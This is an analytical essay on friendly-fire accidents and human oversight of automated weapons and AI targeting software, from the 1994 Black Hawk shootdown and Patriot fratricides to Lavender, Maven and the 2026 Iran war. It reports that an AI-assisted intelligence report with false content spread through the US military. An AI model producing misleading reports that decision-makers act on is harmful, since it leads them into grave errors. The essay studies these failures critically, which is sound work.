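| Stage | How units depend on one another | What people follow | Over northern Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|
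| Designed | Closely, in the planners' minds | Written rules | Planners write common rules to keep all aircraft safe |
| Engineered | Loosely, in daily work | Written rules | Helicopters and fighters seldom meet, so the rules seem excessive |
| Applied | Loosely | Local habits | Each unit adapts the rules to its own work |
| Failed | Closely, and suddenly | Local habits | Fighters meet helicopters deep in the zone |

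The local changes were mostly sensible. Helicopters usually stayed near the border only briefly, so the AWACS crews left them with the controller for traffic to and from the zone instead of handing them over twice. An official exception let the helicopters enter before the fighters had swept the area. Helicopter pilots routinely kept using an identification code meant for flights outside the zone, and told GAO that nobody had corrected them.

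These habits were dangerous because each group expected the others to follow the written rules, but every uneventful flight made the habits look safe. Nobody had told the F-15 pilots about the exception, so they believed the standing orders, which said that no friendly aircraft would be in the zone before them. This hardly mattered on a short trip to Zakhu, but the flight to Irbil put the helicopters in the fighters' path.

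Snook calls the shootdown "a normal accident in a highly reliable organization", in which everyone behaved much as one would expect. GAO's findings fit this account less well. About a week before the shootdown, an airborne command officer told F-15 pilots to break off an interception, and they ignored several calls before obeying. The director of air operations then told the F-15 representative that the officer's word was final. Some of the pilots complained and asked the officer whether he was a "combat player".

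A commander had restated the rule at a meeting a week before, so drift is a poor explanation for breaking it, and operation officials blamed a lack of discipline. Both explanations can be partly right, since a legal adviser to the accident board told GAO that contacting the officer "may not have been common practice". GAO could not establish whether the wingman, who commanded the F-15 squadron, had been at the meeting. It also found it hard to predict whether a report to the officer would have changed the outcome.

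Hindsight is another difficulty. An Air Force official familiar with the investigations counted more than 130 mistakes in the shootdown. Investigators might also find dozens on an uneventful day if they examined it as closely. Without that comparison, they can show that practice had drifted from procedure but not which departures made an accident likely.

Commanders responded with more rules and better equipment. They put helicopter flight times on the daily schedule, gave the helicopters radios that could reach the fighters and had white stripes painted on the rotor blades. One review team made about 140 recommendations, and another made 166 the following year. According to Snook's theory, after a few quiet months some of the new rules would seem excessive, and units would begin to drift from them again.

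### A failure of control

Leveson, Allen and Storey explain the same events differently in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*. In their model, every level of an organisation has to enforce safety constraints on the level below. One constraint here was that fighter pilots must know who else is in the zone. At each level, the analyst asks which instructions were missing or wrong, what people believed about the situation, and what feedback they received.

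The most obvious mistake was that the helicopter pilots were on the wrong radio frequency for the zone. Correcting it would not have let them talk to the F-15s, whose newer radios used an anti-jamming mode that the helicopters lacked. Standing orders required the fighter pilots to switch this mode off when talking to several types of aircraft, but did not list Black Hawks. A former commander of the operation testified that staff had described keeping the helicopters off the zone's frequency as a safety measure.

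Leveson and colleagues call this asynchronous evolution, in which one part of a system changes and the parts that depend on it do not. It affected the organisation as well as the radios. After the mission changed in September 1991, the task force abolished the post that coordinated Army and Air Force flights and did not replace it. By the time of the shootdown, nobody from the helicopter detachment had attended the weekly scheduling meeting for three or four months.

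The task force commander had tried to see for himself how things worked. He flew as a passenger on the helicopters, and the AWACS seemed to track them well. He also flew F-16s, whose pilots received the helicopters' schedules, and he wrongly assumed that every squadron received them. The F-16 squadron's leader had made a special effort to get the schedules because F-16s sometimes flew low. The F-15 squadron's aircraft stayed high, so it had not sought them.

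According to a book by Joan Piper, whose daughter died in the shootdown, helicopter pilots had complained in October 1993 that fighters were locking radar onto their helicopters too often. The pilots asked for radios that could reach the fighters, but got them only after the shootdown.

Snook explains why reasonable people stopped following the rules. Leveson and colleagues identify who could have noticed and what those people needed to know, which is more useful to someone running a weapon crew because it suggests specific checks. Before a unit changes a radio, a code or a handover, it can ask who relies on the old arrangement. It can also compare several crews' actual practice with the written procedure. McCarthy's thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), which Leveson supervised, examines the same danger in ground-based missile systems.

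An analyst who uses the model to look for missing controls at every level will always find some, and the model doesn't show how much each one mattered. The pilots' motives also remain uncertain, because they gave their accounts under threat of prosecution and those accounts changed within a week.

### Is a unit's routine like a habit of mind?

Like automatic processing, a unit's routine starts in response to a cue, runs quickly and takes little deliberation. Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan produced routines in the laboratory in 1994 by having pairs of volunteers play a card game that neither player could finish alone. With practice the pairs became faster and settled into repeated sequences of moves, which they sometimes used even when a shorter solution was available. Cohen and Bacdayan concluded that organisations store routines in their members' procedural memory, the kind people use to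 ride a bicycle.

People following a routine also tend to miss what is new in much the same way. The AWACS crew treated a flight to Irbil like the usual short trip to the border. Telling people about a change may not be enough to alter their behaviour. Shiffrin and Schneider's volunteers kept responding to the old targets after learning that the targets had changed, and the F-15 pilots did not report to the airborne command officer although his authority had just been reaffirmed. The causes may differ, since the volunteers were trying to comply and the pilots perhaps were not.

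Unlike a person, who has a single, limited working memory, a unit can follow a drill and deliberate at the same time. While one operator tracks an aircraft, another can look for evidence that it is harmless. Each member may have information that the others lack, and any of them can object, as somebody on the USS Vincennes did by calling out that the aircraft the ship was tracking might be a commercial flight.

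Several people are much less likely to catch a mistake if they share the same expectation. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes commanding a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. Everyone had already been expecting an approaching enemy, so the reports supported one another less than they seemed to. Ramos thinks that software that flagged contradictions might have helped, but that a person should still make the decision.

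An objection also has to come before the shot. Leveson and colleagues read the rules in force over Iraq as requiring the F-15 pilots to wait for the airborne command officer to approve an attack. In practice the officer had only a veto, and the pilots fired before he used it.

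## The record of air defence crews

The crew of a Patriot battery, the US Army's main air defence missile system, can set it to wait for their approval before firing or to fire unless they veto the shot. Patriot and similar systems provide the longest record of people supervising weapons that can fire by themselves. The public part of that record consists mostly of mistakes, because armed forces investigate a shootdown much more thoroughly than an uneventful shift.

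### Patriot's two modes

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van where two people run the engagement. The computer tracks what the radar detects, classifies each object and picks out the threats. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot before the computer fires, while in automatic mode the computer fires unless an operator stops it from doing so. In either mode, the operator can abort a missile in flight.

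*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier defence against nuclear missiles that the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard's computer would have engaged the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where there were no aircraft to hit by mistake. Patriot operates in lower, more crowded airspace, and its rules for classifying objects were unreliable for unusual or ambiguous ones. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode.

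The Army changed its mind about automatic engagement during the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to take part in each step, so crews switched to automatic mode. Some crews reported close calls with friendly aircraft, but nothing worse happened, and the Army left the war confident in automatic mode. By 2002, its official guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to Kahn and colleagues in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*.

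### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado was flying back to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. The crew queried the aircraft's identification signal and got no reply, so it appeared to them that a missile was heading for their radar.

The Air Force controlled most Patriot launches, but a battery could fire in self-defence without asking permission. One crew did so and hit a Tornado aircraft, killing both men aboard.

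Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the US Army's programme for fitting weapons to their users, gave less than 10 seconds. A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, gave about a minute. The two figures may measure different intervals. The board also thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived from the United States, which limited what the crew knew about other aircraft in the area.

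It is also unclear which mode the battery was in. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot. Hawley describes the second shootdown as automatic, so Kahn and colleagues probably mean the Tornado. If so, the approval step did not prevent the shootdown because the operator had very little to compare the computer's label with.

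### The F/A-18

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but had the crews put their launchers on standby, so the computer could select a target to engage but could not launch a missile.

On 2 April 2003, electromagnetic interference produced a false radar track, which the system reported as an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer who coordinated several batteries from the battalion's command post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready."

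Hawley thinks the director wanted the batteries only to prepare. But they were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready would fire at once. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

The interceptor was a PAC-3, which destroys its target by colliding with it and switches on its own seeker as it gets close. The seeker searched for a ballistic missile but found a nearby US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor steered into the aircraft, killing the pilot. Hawley believes that the launch crew never knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

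An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not terminating the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this unfair and obvious hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The improvised safeguard deserves more of the blame than the director, because it turned a routine order to prepare into an order to shoot, and nobody who gave or received that order had to decide whether the target was real.

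### Two errors in eleven engagements

American Patriot units made 11 engagements during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Nine were successful shots at ballistic missiles, and the other two shot down allied aircraft, killing three airmen. Some later accounts misdate the shootdowns to 2004, the year the Army Research Laboratory began studying them.

Two errors in 11 engagements is a rate of 18 percent, which the Army found unacceptable, but so few cases give only a rough estimate of the risk. If every engagement carried the same risk, independent of the others, a standard 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 2 to 52 percent.

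The rate also depends on the denominator. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the campaign, which gave the batteries millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft. Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. Because enemy missiles are rare, a system can classify nearly every aircraft correctly and still be wrong a large share of the times it fires.

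After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that there is often too little time to ask permission before firing at a ballistic missile, so the rule effectively put Patriot out of action. Patriot units fired no more missiles during that campaign, and by luck no more ballistic missiles came.

### Hawley's diagnosis

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In 1992 he wrote the first version of *The Human Side of Automation*, which warned against relying on automatic mode, but he failed to persuade officials. A warrant officer who helped investigate the shootdowns later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

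In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked the laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train.

They found that the crews trusted Patriot naively, and that the Army had taught them to. Hawley quotes the prevailing attitude as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Yet operational tests before the war had already shown that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft. The developers did not fully fix the problem, and the crews' training and procedures did not cover it, even though the crews were supposed to catch such errors.

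Training was short and consisted mostly of drills. Crews practised air battles much as they practised setting up the equipment, and their units judged them by whether they completed the routine. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training.

Routine personnel practices made this worse by putting inexperienced people in key positions and moving them on before they had mastered the work. *Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) cites research showing that operators of such systems need several years of full-time work to become competent, let alone expert.

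Hawley traces all this to choices designers made years earlier. They automated whatever they could and left the rest to the crew, without checking whether people could do it. An operator who mostly watches a screen gets less practice at judging tracks than one who controls every engagement, but has to judge the hardest tracks.

The diagnosis is persuasive, although it comes from someone who had predicted trouble for a decade and was likely to recognise it. It also does not establish how much each cause contributed. Better training would not have loaded the missing communications equipment onto a ship sooner, and the false missile track was a technical fault. But the Defense Science Board separately recommended giving operators more control and training them on confusing scenarios with surprises. A test in 2006 provided stronger support for the diagnosis.

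### What the Army changed, and what it didn't

The Army accepted that Patriot is not always right, which Hawley regards as perhaps the most important change. Trainees now practise situations like those of 2003, and instructors show them how to question the computer's classification of a track. The Army also added oversight to the chain of people who decide whether to fire. This included a fire coordination centre at battalion level, modelled on the room from which a warship's crew fights, because two people in a van could no longer manage the job alone.

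Engineers replaced the improvised standby arrangement with a feature called Weapon Safe. When it is on, operators have to consent explicitly before the system engages a track, so they don't have to remember what readying a launcher will do.

In 2006 the Army tested the coordination centre and new software meant to correct many of the faults of 2003. Hawley, who took part as an evaluator, reports that simulated fratricides, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The test crews had completed their training events without reaching the required standard, so the test could not show clearly how much the new equipment helped. In 2011 Hawley quoted Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, who had similarly concluded from the most recent Patriot test that the system needed more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

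Hawley's team had meanwhile built a demonstration course around deliberate practice, in which expert operators coached crews through hard cases. The results were good, and units could then buy the extra training equipment. But according to Armed Forces Journal, the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part.

By 2017 training was not much longer, and crews still changed jobs before becoming proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. The Air Force still held the authority for every Patriot shot. The rules had long required "positive human control" over such systems, but nobody had clearly defined it, and Hawley writes that officials accepted little more than "a warm body" at the console as meeting the requirement. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew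 is in practice fully automatic.

That assessment is almost ten years old and covers only the US Army. Ukraine has used Patriot in combat since 2023. After a Ukrainian F-16 crashed during a Russian missile attack in August 2024, Mariana Bezuhla, a member of Ukraine's parliament, said a Patriot battery had shot it down, but her statement alone doesn't establish the cause.

### Patriot and Aegis

The US Navy has used a comparable system, Aegis, on its ships since the 1980s. Kahn and colleagues compare the two to show how an organisation can make automation bias more or less likely. In principle, the systems offer crews much the same choices. The Navy calls Aegis's settings "doctrines", meaning rules that the crew can switch on in advance.

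| What the computer does | Patriot setting | Aegis setting |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves identification to a person | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Labels tracks as friendly, unknown or hostile | Automatic identification | Identification doctrine |
| Picks out threats and prompts a person to fire | Semi-automatic engagement | Auto SM doctrine |
| Fires unless a person halts it | Automatic engagement | Auto-Special doctrine |

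The two services used these settings differently. The Army made automatic engagement the default and taught its crews to trust it. The Navy has several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the identification equipment may be faulty and tells crews to send aircraft to look at an unidentified contact. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army tended to rely on the machine, while the Navy tended to rely on people.

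The comparison is good evidence that the hardware does not determine how much of the work people do. An army that buys a system with an automatic mode still chooses when to use that mode, how many people check the system's output and what they are taught about its faults.

The comparison between Patriot and Aegis is poor evidence about which approach is safer. Kahn and colleagues give no error rates for either service, and conditions differed because the Patriot batteries of 2003 had been set up mainly to stop ballistic missiles. Their picture of Aegis relies heavily on training documents, which describe what crews should do. The Navy's approach also did not prevent the worst accident in the comparison, when USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988. Under the same 1991 manual, if time is short and no correct identification reply arrives, the crew must assume that the contact is an enemy,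 which is how the Patriot crew reasoned about the Tornado.

### USS Gettysburg

On 22 December 2024 local time, a month after Kahn and colleagues published their comparison, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18 fighters returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser shot down one and narrowly missed the other. The Navy released a heavily redacted 152-page investigation in December 2025.

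Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier's group of ships, but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with them. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's crew took no part in planning that day's air strikes on the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been firing at ships in the area. The Houthis hit back earlier than expected with drones and cruise missiles, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. The change surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to raise concerns.

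The ship's equipment was failing too. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, went down for about three hours that evening. The system for identifying friendly aircraft had been breaking down for weeks, and the sailors on watch did not know it wasn't working. Because a helicopter was landing on the ship, the crew kept the radar's coverage reduced until shortly before the shots.

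As the two F/A-18s came in to land, people on Gettysburg believed the carrier had already recovered all its aircraft. They labelled the jets "unknown" and took them for Houthi anti-ship missiles. At 11:25 p.m. GMT Gettysburg launched the first of two missiles. The first jet's crew saw it turn towards them and ejected just before it struck. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. Gettysburg had also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

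Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The carrier group's legal adviser had noticed that a supposed missile was marked with symbols for friendly aircraft. The battle watch captain, who could have ordered a halt, still did not do so for almost five minutes. The order would have had to come within about a minute of the first launch to prevent the second.

The investigators judged that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to the captain. The Navy had removed him from command in January 2025. The investigators also blamed people at several other levels. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little joint training and a lack of both cohesion in the group and "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is about to make a mistake. Breaking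 Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that crew members also relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

The investigators treated the launch as the captain's decision, so the case concerns human approval rather than autonomous firing. It weakens the contrast between the Army's trust in automation and the Navy's scepticism. Gettysburg had a larger team than a Patriot van and a service culture that made people responsible for judgement, but its sailors still assumed that the equipment was working. A rule to distrust the identification system is of little use if nobody tells the crew when the system has failed.

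A Navy officer told reporters that the identification problem also affected other ships. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis, The War Zone reports, and has started 15 training initiatives. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who signed off on the investigation, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the group. If senior commanders had known how unreliable the equipment was, they could have required a second source of identification before crews fired at an unknown aircraft, though this would have slowed the defence against real missiles.

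### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

A newer case shows how easily people can misattribute a shootdown. On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait while Iran was attacking with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command said at the time that Kuwaiti air defences had hit the jets, which suggested a repeat of 2003.

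Later reports blamed a Kuwaiti fighter pilot instead. Valduga (2026) reports in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that specialists who examined footage concluded that a missile from an F/A-18 had hit at least one of the three jets. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) calls the incident Kuwaiti friendly fire, which fits either account. As of late September, public information did not fully explain how the jets had been mistaken for enemies.

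If a pilot fired all the shots, this was a human error that involved no autonomous weapon, and it is more like the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown than the Patriot cases. The evidence that a pilot fired is fairly good for one jet and weaker for the other two. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports a similar case, in which Central Command's preliminary finding is that an American aircraft wrongly targeted an American F-16 on 4 December, forcing its pilot to eject.

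### Has human control become "meaningless"?

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) draw a much broader conclusion from air defence. They catalogued the automated and autonomous features of 28 systems from around the world and examined four failures in detail: the Vincennes shootdown, the Patriot fratricides, and the downing of airliners over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020.

Bode and Watts argue that human control has become "meaningless" in two senses. First, operators can't deliberate, because the systems are too fast and complex and the demands on operators are too great. Second, control has come to mean less as designers have handed more tasks to the systems. Operators who once ran engagements now supervise them, a role Bode and Watts call "minimal but impossibly complex".

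Bode and Watts are most concerned about the precedent set by air defence systems, which at least 89 armed forces use and diplomats tend to treat as unproblematic. They think decades of use have created an unspoken norm that a small human role is acceptable, and that this norm undermines the talks on meaningful human control before any treaty exists.

The 2003 shootdowns fit the first sense well. Hawley goes almost as far, writing that expecting people to supervise a complex automated system reliably is in many respects unreasonable. But four failures cannot show how often control fails across 28 systems, because nobody examined the engagements in which an operator correctly held fire. Automation was also not always the main problem. Iranian investigators attributed the 2020 shootdown to a misaligned radar and an operator who fired without the required permission.

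Air defence crews also shot down friendly aircraft when they controlled their weapons by hand. On the night of 11 July 1943, American gunners in and around Sicily shot down 23 of 144 transport aircraft carrying American paratroopers. The gunners aimed and fired the guns themselves, which gave them more control over each shot than a Patriot crew has. Their results were far worse, so more manual control does not by itself lead to better judgement about what to attack.

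The claim about a norm is partly right. Hawley's "warm body" is the kind of low standard Bode and Watts mean, and it lasted for years without much public debate. But after 2003 the Army gave its operators back an explicit power of consent through Weapon Safe, and the Air Force kept its authority over every shot. Bode and Watts acknowledge that experts' criticism has led to tactical changes, but they object that no state has seriously reconsidered whether to keep adding automation.

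"Meaning-less Human Control" proposes three conditions for meaningful control, besides the ability to abort. Operators must understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, understand the situation, and be able to scrutinise the machine's decisions instead of over-trusting it. These conditions are more useful than the word "meaningless" because they help identify what went wrong. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case did not meet the first, since the order showed no grasp of what the launchers would do. The crew that shot down the Tornado lacked the second, and Gettysburg's captain lacked both the second and a working means of achieving the third.

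Bode and Watts want international law to make the three conditions a hard limit. Applied strictly, the conditions would rule out automatic fire against a salvo of ballistic missiles. Hawley criticises Patriot but still supports such fire, and warns that operators who intervene too much might not cope. A treaty could follow Amoroso and Tamburrini and make an exception for purely defensive systems, but Patriot was doing purely defensive work both times it destroyed an aircraft in 2003. The exception would have to depend on what else is in the air and whether the crew can reliably tell.

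## When software proposes the targets

Intelligence analysts who prepare air strikes have to find their targets, whereas a Patriot crew judges objects that are already flying towards it. Some armies now use software to search for these targets. A person still approves every strike, but sees only the few people or buildings that the software has picked out from a very large number.

### From data to a strike

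Most of these systems follow the same outline:

1. The army feeds in data, such as satellite images, drone video, intercepted calls and phone contacts.
2. The software searches the data. Some programs detect objects in images, while others score people or buildings by how closely they resemble known targets.
3. Someone sets a threshold, and the software lists whatever scores above it, often in order of priority.
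4. An analyst reviews a proposed target, and a commander approves or refuses the strike.
5. A crew carries out the strike, and analysts assess the damage.

The reviewer in step 4 depends on every earlier step. If an old database entry labels a school as a barracks, the reviewer may see the word "barracks" and have no reason to doubt it. Lowering the threshold in step 3 produces more targets and usually a larger share of mistakes.

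### Lavender, according to six officers

The best-known account of such a system is +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation with its partner Local Call. It relies mainly on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023.

According to the officers, the Lavender program learned the characteristics of known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. Four of the officers said it marked some 37,000 people, most of them as junior militants. A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., described 37,000 as the peak and said the number changed with the threshold. B. said that on days with too few targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold".

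The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked. They judged that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then let officers adopt the program's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. Known mistakes included police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

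The remaining check on a junior militant's identity was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. B. spent about 20 seconds on each of dozens of targets a day and felt that a human added nothing except "a stamp of approval". The check could catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a civilian man, such as a brother to whom a militant had given his phone.

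Officers still had to consider harm to bystanders before a strike, but two of the sources said in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Another program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home, and the air force often bombed him there.

### The Israeli military's account

The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) confirms that it uses Lavender and a second tool, Habsora ("the Gospel"), but calls it "completely false" that these tools select targets autonomously. Its statement, last updated in October 2026, describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. Habsora suggests buildings and other objects that an analyst might investigate.

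The military's written procedure requires a trained analyst to identify each target and an authorised intelligence officer to approve the identification. An operational commander then decides whether to strike. Staff must weigh the expected military advantage against the civilian harm for each strike separately, and neither tool may be the only basis for choosing a target.

The officers' account of what they did could be partly consistent with the procedure set for analysts if a unit counted 20 seconds of listening to a voice as the required examination. The two conflict more directly over who decided this. If the army authorised the short check after seeing the sample, as the officers said, it was a policy rather than the kind of gradual drift that Snook describes.

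Some of the evidence is firmer than testimony. The magazine obtained footage and slides of a 2023 lecture by the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. The speaker described a system that compares people with known militants, adding, "We rank the results and determine the threshold", and stressed that people make the final decisions. This is hard to reconcile with the IDF's denial to The Guardian that it used an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". But the speaker was describing an operation in 2021, so the lecture does not show how carefully officers checked names two years later.

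The 37,000 names, the 90 percent accuracy, the single check and the permitted number of civilian deaths all rest on testimony. The 20-second figure appears to come from B. alone. Fortune (2024) could not verify the sources' accounts and noted that the magazine named none of them. The officers also disagreed about timing. The army reportedly gave its sweeping approval after about two weeks, yet one officer said that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two.

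Even so, several officers described the same procedure, and some had approved the strikes they described, which gives their accounts weight. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) adds that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The dispute is mainly about what people did with the targets it produced.

### How long 37,000 reviews take

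B.'s figure allows a simple calculation:

*37,000 reviews × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours*

At this pace, one officer could review all 37,000 people in 26 eight-hour shifts. Nobody has said that officers reviewed everyone, so the total only indicates scale. The table compares it with longer reviews by a hypothetical team of 50 analysts, each working eight hours a day.

| Time per review | Total time | Time for 50 analysts |
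|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | Half a day |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 hours | 8 days |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | 46 days |

The army could therefore have checked for longer if it had accepted a slower pace or assigned more people. One of the officers defended the short check by saying that a junior militant did not justify the manpower and time. This is an argument about whether a longer check was worth an officer's time given the risk of killing a civilian, not about whether one was possible.

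The sample measured the 10 percent error rate at whatever threshold the army was using at the time. At that rate, a list of 37,000 people would include 3,700 wrongly marked, but a list made with a lower threshold could include more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sample came from a stricter list of 20,000 names, of which 2,000 were wrong. If a lower threshold then added 17,000 people and 30 percent of those were wrong, the full list would contain 7,100 errors, or 19 percent. An army therefore has to take a new sample each time it changes the threshold.

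B. defended relying on the program, arguing that a "statistical mechanism" deserves far more trust than a soldier whose friend has just been killed. This is a serious argument, because grief and anger can distort a person's judgement and a program applies the same rule to everyone. To show that Lavender was safer, however, the army would have to compare the program's errors with those of analysts working without it, and it has not published such a comparison.

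### Maven Smart System

The main American system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main industry partner.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how Maven combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected it to 179 data sources in 2024. Computer vision programs draw a yellow box around each possible target. A user can select one and compare the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The software ranks these options by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same program.

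The best public figures on Maven's effects come from exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) examines how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system in an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon. A targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to C4ISRNET, an Army general said in 2024 that soldiers could now pass on a target in under a minute. Army leaders hoped that units would eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target.

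If all 20 people in a cell worked separately on those 1,000 decisions, they could spend 72 seconds on each. If only five of them had the authority to decide, they would have 18 seconds per decision, slightly less than B. reported spending in Israel. Many targets may be easy to dismiss, which would leave more time for the others. The exercises measured efficiency against practice targets, so they give little information about how often a busy cell would approve a civilian object as a target.

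In an older test, Maven identified objects less accurately than human analysts. It was correct about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the analysts, according to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 percent. Computer vision has probably improved since then. The percentages combine missed targets with false ones, so they don't show how many of Maven's proposals were wrong.

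Maven also uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Analysts can question them in ordinary language and use them to search for patterns in thousands of detections or propose courses of action. An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models had increased the speed of targeting fivefold, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The first such model in Maven was Claude, which Anthropic supplied through Palantir.

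### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before Maven. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the total at 13,000 after a month. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that average is not a reliable measure of how long each review took, because teams can review targets in parallel and planners may have prepared many of them before the war.

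According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), senior US officials said the Pentagon used Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Times's account fits better with CSIS's explanation of the system, in which separate programs detect objects and the language model helps people use the results.

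A language model can still mislead a commander without proposing any target. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a false report that circulated across the US military during the war. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning a response. The article's sources said that the military had used AI for the report. March and Simon's uncertainty absorption is a particular danger here, because readers of a well-written summary see few signs of how weak the evidence is.

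### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media gave a total of 182.

The Pentagon investigated the strike but had not published its findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor. Lawmakers had demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Public information about the cause therefore comes from satellite images and from officials and others who spoke to journalists, most of them anonymously.

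They largely agree about the first mistake. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, wrote in March that a US "targeting error" led to the strike. A CNN report on KEYT's website says the military relied partly on outdated intelligence that described the site as a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The school stood beside a larger Guard compound. The Washington Post (2026) found from satellite images that separate entrances had appeared by early 2016, and that a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

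According to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises, a US military analyst recorded changes at the site years before the strike, but the people preparing the attack missed the note, and their computer systems did not exchange information. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites three CNN sources who said that the Pentagon's target-development software contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but that staff ignored them for "expediency".

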